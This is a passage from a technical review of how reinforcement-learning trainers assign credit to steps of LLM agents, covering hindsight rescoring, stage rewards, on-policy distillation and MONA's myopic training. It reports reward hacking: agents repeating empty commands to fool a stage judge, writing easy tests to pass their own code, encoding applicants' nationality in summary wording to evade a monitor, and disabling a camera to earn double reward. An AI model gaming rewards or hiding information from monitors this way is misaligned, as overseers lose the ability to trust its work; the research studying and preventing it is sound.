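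The size of the gain depends on the settings. With plain differences in log-probability, the 4B model scored 32.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, between GRPO and the full method. When the researchers spread credit over too many later calls, the score fell to 28.9, below GRPO. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the researchers compared settings on the same benchmark they used for the headline result. The gains on the three web benchmarks are therefore better evidence that the method works.

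#### Which calls get the credit

In one successful attempt, the agent had to name the venue where a Filipino Olympian beat a Nepali boxer. Its first search earned 0.88. Opening a match report that named the Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall earned 5.86. It then searched the page for the name to confirm it, which earned 0.00.

In one failed attempt, the agent had to find how many of three women in a programme had a particular surname. It had gathered enough for the frozen model to predict the right answer, 2. It then searched an incomplete episode page for "Bush", found no matches, and concluded that the answer was 0. That last search received a score of −4.05. An outcome reward would have penalised the useful earlier calls as much as the last search.

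These figures are so large that they are probably plain differences in log-probability, not the logarithmic credits used in training, but they still show which steps get credit. They also suggest that TRACE might discourage careful checking in tasks where the agent is usually right. A check gets credit only when the agent was wrong. When the agent already has the right answer, a check gets no credit if it confirms the answer and a large penalty if its result is misleading.

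The method needs a short correct answer that the trainer knows in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to software repair, where the answer may be a change to several files. Many different changes can fix the same fault, and good progress towards one wouldn't necessarily make another more predictable.

### Hindsight: rescoring actions after a success

Another approach waits until an attempt has succeeded, then looks back to see which actions fit that ending. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their version HCAPO. It rests on an earlier result in reinforcement learning theory, which weights an action's return by

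(probability of the action, given the ending) / (probability of the action beforehand)

Suppose an agent picks up the key in 20% of all attempts, but in 80% of the attempts that end with an open door. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 4, so picking up the key gets four times the usual credit. If the agent hums a tune in half of all attempts and half of the successful ones, the ratio is 1, so humming gets the usual credit.

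HCAPO estimates the ratio's numerator by adding the successful ending to the language model's prompt and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. The denominator is the average of these hindsight scores over the attempt. If three actions score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and their ratios are 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43. The trainer limits extreme ratios, multiplies each ratio by the discounted outcome, and adds the normalised result to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it drops negative corrections, so hindsight can increase an action's credit but not reduce it.

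Tan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 91.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the figures were 73.8% and 66.1%. They took GRPO's success rates from an earlier paper, whose settings they copied. The agent needed about 5.8 steps per shopping task instead of 7.8, and the scoring took up only 8.3% of training time.

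The average in the denominator is a weak substitute for the probability the theory requires. An action that the model always finds predictable, such as looking around on entering a room, gets a high ratio even if knowing the ending makes it no more likely. HCAPO may therefore partly reward ordinary, predictable actions, which are often but not always useful. It also can't help before the first success, because a failed attempt has an outcome of zero, and zero times any ratio is zero.

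### Lean4AgenticRL: penalties for ritual tool calls

Although software repair has no short answer to predict, it has recognisable stages, such as finding the relevant files, reproducing the fault, fixing it and running the tests. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for completing these stages. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan. A language model turns the plan into a list of stages with conditions for completing each one, then assigns every action to a stage. Programs written in Python or Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, test the conditions that can be decided exactly, and a language model judges the rest.

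An attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 if it solves the task and −1 otherwise. The actions in a stage then receive one of four rewards.

| | Stage completed | Stage not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The trainer uses the stage rewards only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. Between those limits, the outcome alone separates the attempts well enough. The trainer then compares each action only with actions from the same stage in other attempts, so that a file search isn't compared with a test run.

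An agent can fool the model that judges the stages. For example, if a condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore added programs that flag this kind of behavior, including repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A flagged call gets a reward of at most −1, even in an attempt that solves the task. Unflagged calls get no extra reward, so the agent can't collect reward just by making calls that avoid the flags.

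The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalties. It solved 56.0% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified after training with the penalties and 49.4% after training without them. Without the penalties, it also made 18.7% more tool calls and repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training. The repeated and empty commands filled its context without contributing to a repair, which almost never happened with the penalties.

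That is good evidence that the stage rewards encourage gaming and that simple checks can suppress the forms the designers anticipated. Some incentive seems to remain in the reward table. When every attempt at a task fails, a flagged call in a completed stage gets −1, which is more than the −1.2 for an uncompleted stage. The other actions in that stage keep their −0.8, even if the judge marked it complete only because of the ritual. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the gap between −0.8 and −1.2, as it does with a small novelty bonus. If half the actions get each reward, their advantages are +1 and −1. A new ritual that no program detects could therefore spread quickly.

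The full training run raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified. A 27-billion-parameter model that already solved 83.0% improved only to 84.2%, though it gained 7.7 points on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In a shorter comparison on software faults, a model trained on the outcome alone improved for 15 steps but had lost nearly all of that gain by step 20, while the model trained with stage rewards kept improving. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stage rewards.

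### VETTA: a denser reward with a lower success rate

A trainer can also leave the reward sparse and have a value function divide up the credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a small network to estimate the expected return before each of the agent's responses and before each token within it. The advantage of a token is

turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in the response)

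where α is a weight. The first term rates the response as a whole, and the second shifts credit between its tokens without changing the average. On WebShop, subtracting the average made a large difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 72.8% of the time with this formula and 55.0% when the researchers simply added the two advantages.

The researchers also trained agents with two rewards on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The sparse reward was 10 for solving the puzzle. The dense one added 1 when a box entered a target, and subtracted 1 when a box left a target and 0.1 for every step. VETTA solved 84.9% of the puzzles with the sparse reward and 80.7% with the dense one.

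Other training methods responded differently. With the dense reward, GRPO improved from 29% to 61%, while GiGPO, which also compares actions taken in the same state, fell from 64% to 48%. A method that estimates values once per response scored about 78% with either reward. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model three times on the same 128 boards but seem to have trained each only once, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance in training.

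Despite its name, the dense reward also gave the agent little feedback before it solved the puzzle. Each board had only one box, so the agent earned the reward for pushing a box onto a target only when it solved the puzzle. Until then, it lost 0.1 per step, whether the step was good or bad. This penalty did give quick solutions a higher total reward than slow ones, which may have helped GRPO when several attempts in a group succeeded. A reward for pushing the box closer to the target would have better tested whether feedback along the way helps.

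### Checking step scores before training on them

All these methods measure something easier than whether an action helped. Zhang points out that process reward models, judges and value estimates remain proxies until someone checks them against what happens when the agent acts differently.

Records of past attempts may not show which step is better, however many there are. Suppose an agent edits file A whenever a hidden setting is on and file B whenever it is off, and every attempt succeeds. Editing A might work under both settings and editing B only when the setting is off, or editing B might work under both and editing A only when the setting is on. The records fit both possibilities equally well, so an analyst who sees only the text of the attempts can't tell whether choosing A over B generally helps or hurts.

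To test an action directly, the trainer returns to the state just before it, tries both that action and an alternative, lets the same policy finish each attempt, and compares the success rates. The trainer has to restore the environment as well as feed the earlier text back into the language model because, as Zhang notes, the agent may have changed files or started programs that the text doesn't fully record. Restoring the environment is easy with a saved copy of a virtual machine and usually impossible with a live website.

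Such tests take too much computation to run on every step, because telling a success rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 attempts with each action. But a designer can test a few dozen steps that received large positive or negative scores, along with some that scored zero. If the large scores don't match real changes in the success rate, training on them will teach the agent to earn higher scores without succeeding more often.

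## Scoring every token against a teacher model

A language model that can already do a task can score each token of an answer without the extra training a process reward model needs, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, computes the probability of each token in it. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and less likely to write the others.

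### The reward for one token

The reward for each token the student writes is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

where both models see the same prompt and the same text so far. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the reward is log 2, or +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.001 and the student gave it 0.2, the reward is −5.3.

The student can't keep collecting this reward, because it shrinks as the two models come to agree. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first token earns +0.69 and the second −0.56, so the student's average reward is −0.18. This average is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average reward is never positive,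 and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A loop like the ones human praise creates would therefore earn at most zero on average.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) sets the discount factor to zero, so each token gets credit only for its own score. Larger values did not improve results. If each token also got credit for the scores of all later tokens, a student that couldn't match its teacher might raise its total by stopping early, since each further token lowers the total on average.

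### Why the student writes the answers

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to reproduce answers written by the teacher, so it practises only on text that the teacher would write. If it departs from the teacher's usual path once in every thousand tokens, it has a 0.7% chance of staying on that path through a 5,000-token solution. After its first mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which included no examples of how to recover.

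*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) adapted its method from research on imitation in robots, where an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation's gains over the starting model were 2.1 times those of the usual methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school arithmetic. On summarisation, the smallest student did better with on-policy distillation on 5% of the articles, without human summaries, than with conventional distillation on the full set.

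They also compared reverse KL with forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. A small student trained to cover all of it can end up giving too much probability to text the teacher would rarely produce. Reverse KL makes the student concentrate on text the teacher is likely to produce, which often gives better but less varied answers. Which one worked best depended on the task.

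The method became prominent with the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team trained its six smaller models in two phases, first on answers from larger Qwen3 models and then on answers the smaller models wrote themselves. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also process images. In 2026, Fu, Huang and colleagues described on-policy distillation as increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents, citing GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples.

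### Compute and scores against reinforcement learning

The Qwen team took one model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on teachers' answers, and continued in two ways on mathematics and code.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

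Distillation scored higher on all three benchmarks with a tenth of the computing time. But the 1,800 hours exclude the reinforcement learning used to improve the teacher, and the Qwen team doesn't say whether that figure includes running the teacher during distillation. Distillation saves computing time for an organisation that already has a suitable teacher or can use one teacher for six students, but an organisation training its strongest model has no such teacher.

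The team also reports that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Each set has 30 problems, so each increase is one problem, which is too little to show that distillation expands what a model can do.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the exercise with a version of Qwen3-8B that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 written solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by training on more written solutions would take 9 to 30 times as much compute, based on extending a trend to 2 million prompts. The lower figure leaves out the compute needed to produce the teacher's solutions, and the higher one includes it. The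 lab did not run reinforcement learning for this comparison, but judged that it would take about as much compute as training on more written solutions.

A second experiment is a cleaner test of the denser signal. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for the original model. The student matched the teacher in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. The two models had the same size and starting point, so the speedup comes from the training signal. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn an already discovered way of solving problems with little compute. The method doesn't reduce the compute needed to discover it, because the teacher still had to go through the first 70 steps.

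In a further test, the student wrote 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem over 20 training steps and came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on one problem often makes a model memorise the answer, but here the student was learning to match the teacher's token probabilities at thousands of points in each attempt.

Scoring takes fairly little time because the teacher can process all the tokens of an answer in one pass, while the student has to generate them one after another. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher and 1,043 seconds when three models, one of them twice that size, scored every answer.

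### What the method requires

The teacher has to be able to do the task. In Verma's handbook, validating the teacher is "stage 0", before any distillation. A smaller model can be a better teacher than a larger one. Thinking Machines planned to use Qwen3-32B but found that Qwen3-8B worked slightly better. The teacher must also give sensible probabilities after the student's mistakes, which may lead to text the teacher would never have written.

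The student and teacher need compatible tokens. If the student writes "unlocked" as "un" and "locked" while the teacher treats it as a single token, the student's two probabilities have no matching teacher probabilities. Choosing both models from one family usually avoids the problem. Otherwise the program has to group tokens into stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. The trainer also needs the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

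The student must already produce usable attempts, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The teacher can only score tokens that the student writes. If the student gives the right next step a probability of one in 100,000, it will rarely write that step and so rarely be rewarded for it. This is why the Qwen team and Thinking Machines both began by training the student on answers the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation lets the student learn from a group of attempts that all fail, but it doesn't entirely solve the exploration problem.

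An agent's transcript also contains search results, error messages and other text that tools returned. Both models need to read this text, but the program should mask it, giving its tokens no weight in training. Otherwise, training would reward the student for the wording of a web page and could teach it to invent search results instead of calling the tool.

### Extreme negative scores

A token's score has no lower limit. In the first example, one token with a score of −5.3 outweighs seven with +0.69. A weak student often writes tokens to which its teacher assigns almost no probability, and these can dominate an update.

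Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) observed the effect in *SAVOR* when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. With the plain reward, the student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose to 11.3% by step 150, then fell to 10.5% by step 300. The entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are, had dropped from 1.24 to as low as 0.13, so it was writing nearly the same thing every time.

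An earlier repair, TOP-D, has the student aim for a mixture of its own probabilities and the teacher's. If the teacher's share of the mixture is α, the reward becomes

log(1 − α + α × teacher's probability / student's probability)

which can't fall below log(1 − α). With α at 0.3, the score of −5.3 becomes −0.35 and the score of +0.69 becomes +0.26. The bad token now counts for little more than the good one.

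For each batch of answers, SAVOR chooses the largest α that keeps the mixture within a fixed KL divergence of the student, so α is smaller when the models disagree more. In the experiments, α ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. SAVOR then trains on the batch two or three times with the same scores, while the other two methods discard it after one pass.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens the teacher scored | Training time (TOP-D = 1) |
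|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward, 300 steps | 10.5% | 306 million | |
| TOP-D, 300 steps | 15.4% | 293 million | 1 |
| SAVOR, two passes, 300 steps | 17.8% | 293 million | 1.65 |
| SAVOR, three passes, 300 steps | 19.4% | 291 million | 2.19 |
| SAVOR, three passes, 100 steps | 15.4% | 96 million | 0.72 |
| SAVOR, three passes, 150 steps | 15.6% | 145 million | 1.09 |

SAVOR reached TOP-D's final accuracy with a third of the teacher's work and 28% less time. With roughly equal training time, however, their accuracies were almost the same, at 15.6% and 15.4%. SAVOR's 19.4% took more than twice as long, and Zheng and colleagues did not train TOP-D for that long. SAVOR is therefore most attractive when querying the teacher is the main expense. Each result comes from one training run with one pair of models.

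A shorter experiment shows why the cap has to suit the number of passes. After one pass, a fixed α of 0.3 scored 2.3% on three AIME sets, compared with 1.8% for the adaptive α. After two passes, the fixed α scored 3.0% and the adaptive α 3.7%. Tuning α on single passes would therefore have favored the fixed value, which gained less from reuse.

### Learning from a change in the teacher

The plain reward is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so it doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, below the 81.4% of Qwen3-32B, the smaller of the two teachers that the Qwen team used.

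Direct-OPD, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2026, compares two versions of a small teacher, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, give the reward as

log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

If reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for a token from 0.1 to 0.3, the student gets a reward of ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ +1.10 for writing it. The student can be larger and better than the teacher because it learns the direction in which the teacher improved, not its level of skill. The compute-intensive reinforcement learning takes place on the smaller teacher model.

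This reward doesn't shrink as the student learns. Suppose training raised the teacher's probability for one token from 0.01 to 0.04 and for another from 0.5 to 0.7. The student earns 1.39 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so if it only maximised this reward, it would always choose the first, even though the trained teacher picks that token only 4% of the time. Direct-OPD therefore also penalises the student for moving away from its own starting probabilities. If that penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by the ratio of the teacher's probability after training to its probability before, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

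The ratio also doesn't show how much the teacher's behaviour changed. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 gets the same +0.69 as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6, although the teacher will almost never write the first token either way. Zhao and colleagues measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each version from the midpoint between them. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, this divergence is over 5,000 times larger for the second rise than for the first. To fix the problem, they keep only the 10% of positions in each answer where the two versions differ most, which requires no extra model calls.

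They tested it with two 1.5-billion-parameter teachers, JustRL and QuestA, on 93 competition problems that they had not used to choose when to stop training.

| Student | Before | JustRL, all tokens | JustRL, top 10% | QuestA, all tokens | QuestA, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
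| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 37.6 | 38.6 |

Direct-OPD added 2.8 points on average, and selecting tokens added nearly one more. That extra gain is small, but selecting tokens has further support, because a student trained only on the positions with the least change became worse than it was before training, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen3-8B gained the least, so it is less clear how much a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher can help a much stronger student.

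*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a related method, ExOPD, that sets a target beyond the teacher. The method compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before reinforcement learning, and extends the improvement in the same direction.

### The same model as teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is another copy of the student with some advantage, most simply extra information. Suppose the student writes a program that crashes because of an undefined variable. The teacher copy reads the same program with the error message added to its prompt. It gives the name of that variable a probability of 0.05, where the student gave it 0.4, so the token's reward is −2.1. This method needs no larger model, both copies split text into the same tokens, and the signal is available even if every attempt failed.

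The added information can also distort the scores. A teacher that has been shown the answer, 42, may assign "42" a high probability after a single line of working. If the teacher assigns it 0.9 and the student assigns it 0.01, the student would receive a score of +4.5 for stating an answer it could not yet have worked out. This rewards a habit that amounts to guessing on new problems. An error message is usually safer because it describes a fault without revealing the whole solution. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues treat the choice of what to show the teacher as an open question in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*.

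A teacher's advantage over the student can also come from its training. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then trained the resulting model on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

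In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) made a teacher by overtraining a copy of the student. They collected attempts at 1,000 problems from each of two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and graded the final answers. Training usually makes only about four updates on such a batch, but the copies needed dozens to learn most of what they could from it. By then, their token probabilities had also changed in ways that had little to do with solving problems.

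The original model then became the student and learned from the overtrained copy, with a limit on how far it could move. It performed as well as the copy or better while changing much less. Chen and colleagues based the reward on a comparison between the copy and the student as it was at the start, not as it learned. Like the reward in Direct-OPD, this reward doesn't shrink as the student catches up, and they found that it gave the student a better chance of surpassing its teacher.

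### Agreement without success

Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" in the sense that a small divergence always means behaviour the teacher considers likely, but that behaviour can be incorrect. A student that matched Qwen3-32B perfectly would get the highest possible average reward and still fail nearly one in five attempts at AIME 2024. A student can game this reward by agreeing with the teacher where the teacher is wrong, because the reward doesn't measure correctness.

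A score can also miss an error that the teacher would never make itself. The researchers show a student's answer to a puzzle about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the puzzle correctly, penalised the phrases that led the student to do this. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. Similarly, a student stuck repeating a sentence might receive almost no penalty for each repetition, because the teacher would also expect the repetition to continue.

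Adding an outcome reward gives training some information about success that doesn't come from the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues had already combined the two in 2023, by maximising

(1 − α) × task reward − α × divergence from the teacher

where α sets the balance. They used this to train a summariser, with a task reward from a model that judged whether the article supported the summary. The student's summaries became more faithful to the articles than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger. More weight on the teacher improved the match with human summaries but reduced the gain in faithfulness. The judge in that experiment was itself a model that a student could learn to fool, whereas for mathematics or code the task reward can come from checked answers or tests.

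## Approving each step without rewarding its consequences

Adding an outcome reward helps where the teacher is wrong about what will succeed. But it also reinforces any plan that ends in a good score, including plans the designer would reject if they understood them. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose training each step without using its later results. The agent earns reward for a step only if an overseer, their word for the teacher, can see in advance why the step is good.

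### The case for judging steps in advance

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal of their own. An overseer has no reason to approve the first step of a plan they don't understand, so the agent has no reason to take that step.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, whose organisation Ought was building an AI research assistant, made a broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers divide a task into pieces that people can understand, then supervise the reasoning in each. At the other, designers optimise the whole system for its final results. A business adviser trained on outcomes would learn to make decisions that had proved profitable, while one trained on process would learn to make decisions that looked good beforehand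 to a human supervisor with the tools to examine them thoroughly.

People already trust some projects because they understand how they should work, not because they have seen similar projects succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's practical argument is that some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years, produce no outcome in time to train on. Their safety argument is that designers can't specify everything they want, so any outcome measure is a stand-in, and a sufficiently capable system may eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the task. But they concede that training a whole system for one metric nearly always gives a better score on that metric, and that this approach had already displaced more structured systems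 in vision and language. DeepSeek's later success with R1 fits the same pattern.

### How step rewards can still teach a bad plan

Judging each step isn't enough if the training algorithm then adds up the judgements. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the second step is the share of its own tests that the program passes. For the first step, the overseer scores easy tests slightly lower than thorough ones, because the easy tests are correct but look a little odd.

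| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.8 |

An agent trained on the total reward learns to write easy tests, although the overseer preferred thorough ones. The program's undeserved reward reinforces the earlier step of writing the easy tests that made it possible. Discounting leads the agent to write thorough tests instead only if γ is below 0.25.

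In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient. An overseer who looks at one step at a time may find nothing wrong, since every test is correct and the program passes them all. A designer can correct the reward only after noticing the problem.

The usual terminology obscures the difference between scoring steps and training on each one separately. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, told Filan on the podcast AXRP that some people had used "process supervision" to mean what MONA does, but that the term now typically means rewarding individual steps and still training on the sum of those rewards.

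### The two objectives

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because it considers one step at a time, but the overseer looks ahead when judging each step. Let rᵢ be the immediate reward for step i, and fᵢ the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to maximise at step i | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … | rᵢ + fᵢ |
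| Source of foresight | Rewards from later steps | The overseer's forecast |

In the example, MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. Training rewards the second step separately for passing them. TAMER ignores future praise in the same way. To implement MONA, the training program splits each attempt into single steps, adds the forecasts to the rewards, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

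In a long task, the agent learns mostly from the forecasts. In the key-and-door room, every reward before the last is zero, so without forecasts the agent would learn only to open the door once it was at the door with the key. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts equal the value function of the best policy, MONA's best policy is also the best policy for the task.

They also prove that the agent can outperform an imperfect overseer. Suppose the overseer makes half of their moves at random, wasting them, and takes about 40 steps to open the door in the forgiving room. The overseer would still do better starting from a square nearer to their next target. An agent trained on accurate forecasts of the overseer's performance would therefore go straight to the key and then the door, in 20 steps. The theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the overseer, but ordinary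 training can outperform the overseer by much more.

With MONA, the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, because its objective doesn't include them. It still has an incentive to influence the current reward and approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks designed to make gaming easy to observe. They gave both methods the same feedback, so the main difference was whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

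The first task resembles the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem, then a program to pass them. A fixed language model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the Gemini model to program badly, because it had already trained heavily on such problems and would otherwise have had little left to learn. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. In the example, that weighting would increase the advantage of easy tests from 0.3 to 0.39.

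In the second task, the model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each incorrect one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

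The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that interferes with the camera can push in both boxes and earn about twice as much.

The grid percentages in the table come from data that the researchers released, as reported by Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

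| Task | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, MONA | Intended performance, ordinary training | Intended performance, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and program | Higher | Lower | Worse on separate, high-quality tests | Better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Loan decisions | Close to 1 | About 0.4 | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | About 2 for pushing in both boxes | About 1 for pushing in one box | 7.7% of attempts | 99.9% of attempts |

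In the loan task, both agents kept their penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor barely distinguished between them. The researchers exposed the difference by changing only the applicant's nationality. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through subtle differences in wording.

MONA also removed gaming that an agent had already learned. When the researchers started with an agent that always gamed the camera, MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the bad strategy.

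The programming result is harder to interpret. Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't write easy tests anyway, if the first reward measured only whether the tests were correct. Lindner thought the rating model probably gave slightly higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions didn't mention them. He also expected the agent to start with a tendency to write reasonable tests. The researchers didn't try a reward that measured correctness alone.

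MONA prevents the program's reward from making easy tests more attractive, but it doesn't penalise them. If the overseer rates easy and thorough tests equally, the agent's initial habits may determine which kind it writes.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer's forecast depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as that summary's approval. The agent could no longer cooperate with its own later step, but gaming returned even though training still considered only one step. The agent learned to vary the tone of its summaries with nationality, which influenced the frozen model's decisions.

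Step scores estimated from outcomes, such as those in Math-Shepherd, are therefore unsuitable as approval. Even if they accurately reflect which steps lead to a high reward, they will also be high for steps that lead to an undeserved one.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the most cautious end, the overseer asks whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole attempt in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect that the overseer should often predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. This lets the agent use plans that the overseer could recognise as good but couldn't carry out.

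An overseer could also consult a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. But in the loan task, traders might notice a hidden reference to nationality in the summary and bet that the agent will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it was likely to succeed.

Filan identified a more general weakness, which arises when an overseer correctly predicts a good result but misses the bad means of reaching it, as with a company structure that will make money through misconduct. An overseer who can't foresee the undeserved success won't reward the steps towards it, and one who foresees it and understands how it would happen can reject it. Lindner agreed that the failure Filan described could happen, particularly with prediction markets, but thought the other two situations more likely.

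Richard Ngo raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020. In his example, as Filan recounts it, an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda. One-step training then rewards the beginning of a harmful long-term plan.

Lindner replied that such a policy might earn the highest possible approval, but that training was unlikely to find it. The agent would have to reach it through small changes that each looked better to the overseer than the alternatives. Filan then described a case in which every small change would earn more approval. Lindner had no argument against it and questioned only how likely it was. Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against this either, because the first steps of a bad plan can look best for other reasons.

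### Replacing the ideal overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the forecasts came from a policy that already performed the task perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues also tested forecasts with random errors added. Even when the errors were large, the agent could perform well without gaming if it was trained over the right number of steps. One step was not always enough, and too many led to gaming again.

A preprint by Heath, an independent researcher, tests approval learned from examples. One classifier predicts the probability that an action comes from an attempt with the intended behaviour, and another predicts the probability that it comes from an attempt with gaming. The reward for each step is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never gamed the camera, but it performed the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts.

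That is weak evidence about safety because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom pushes in one box has had little chance to learn to push in two. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or brought back the gaming. Heath also confirmed the original contrast using the released data, without repeating the full training.

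### Gaming within one step

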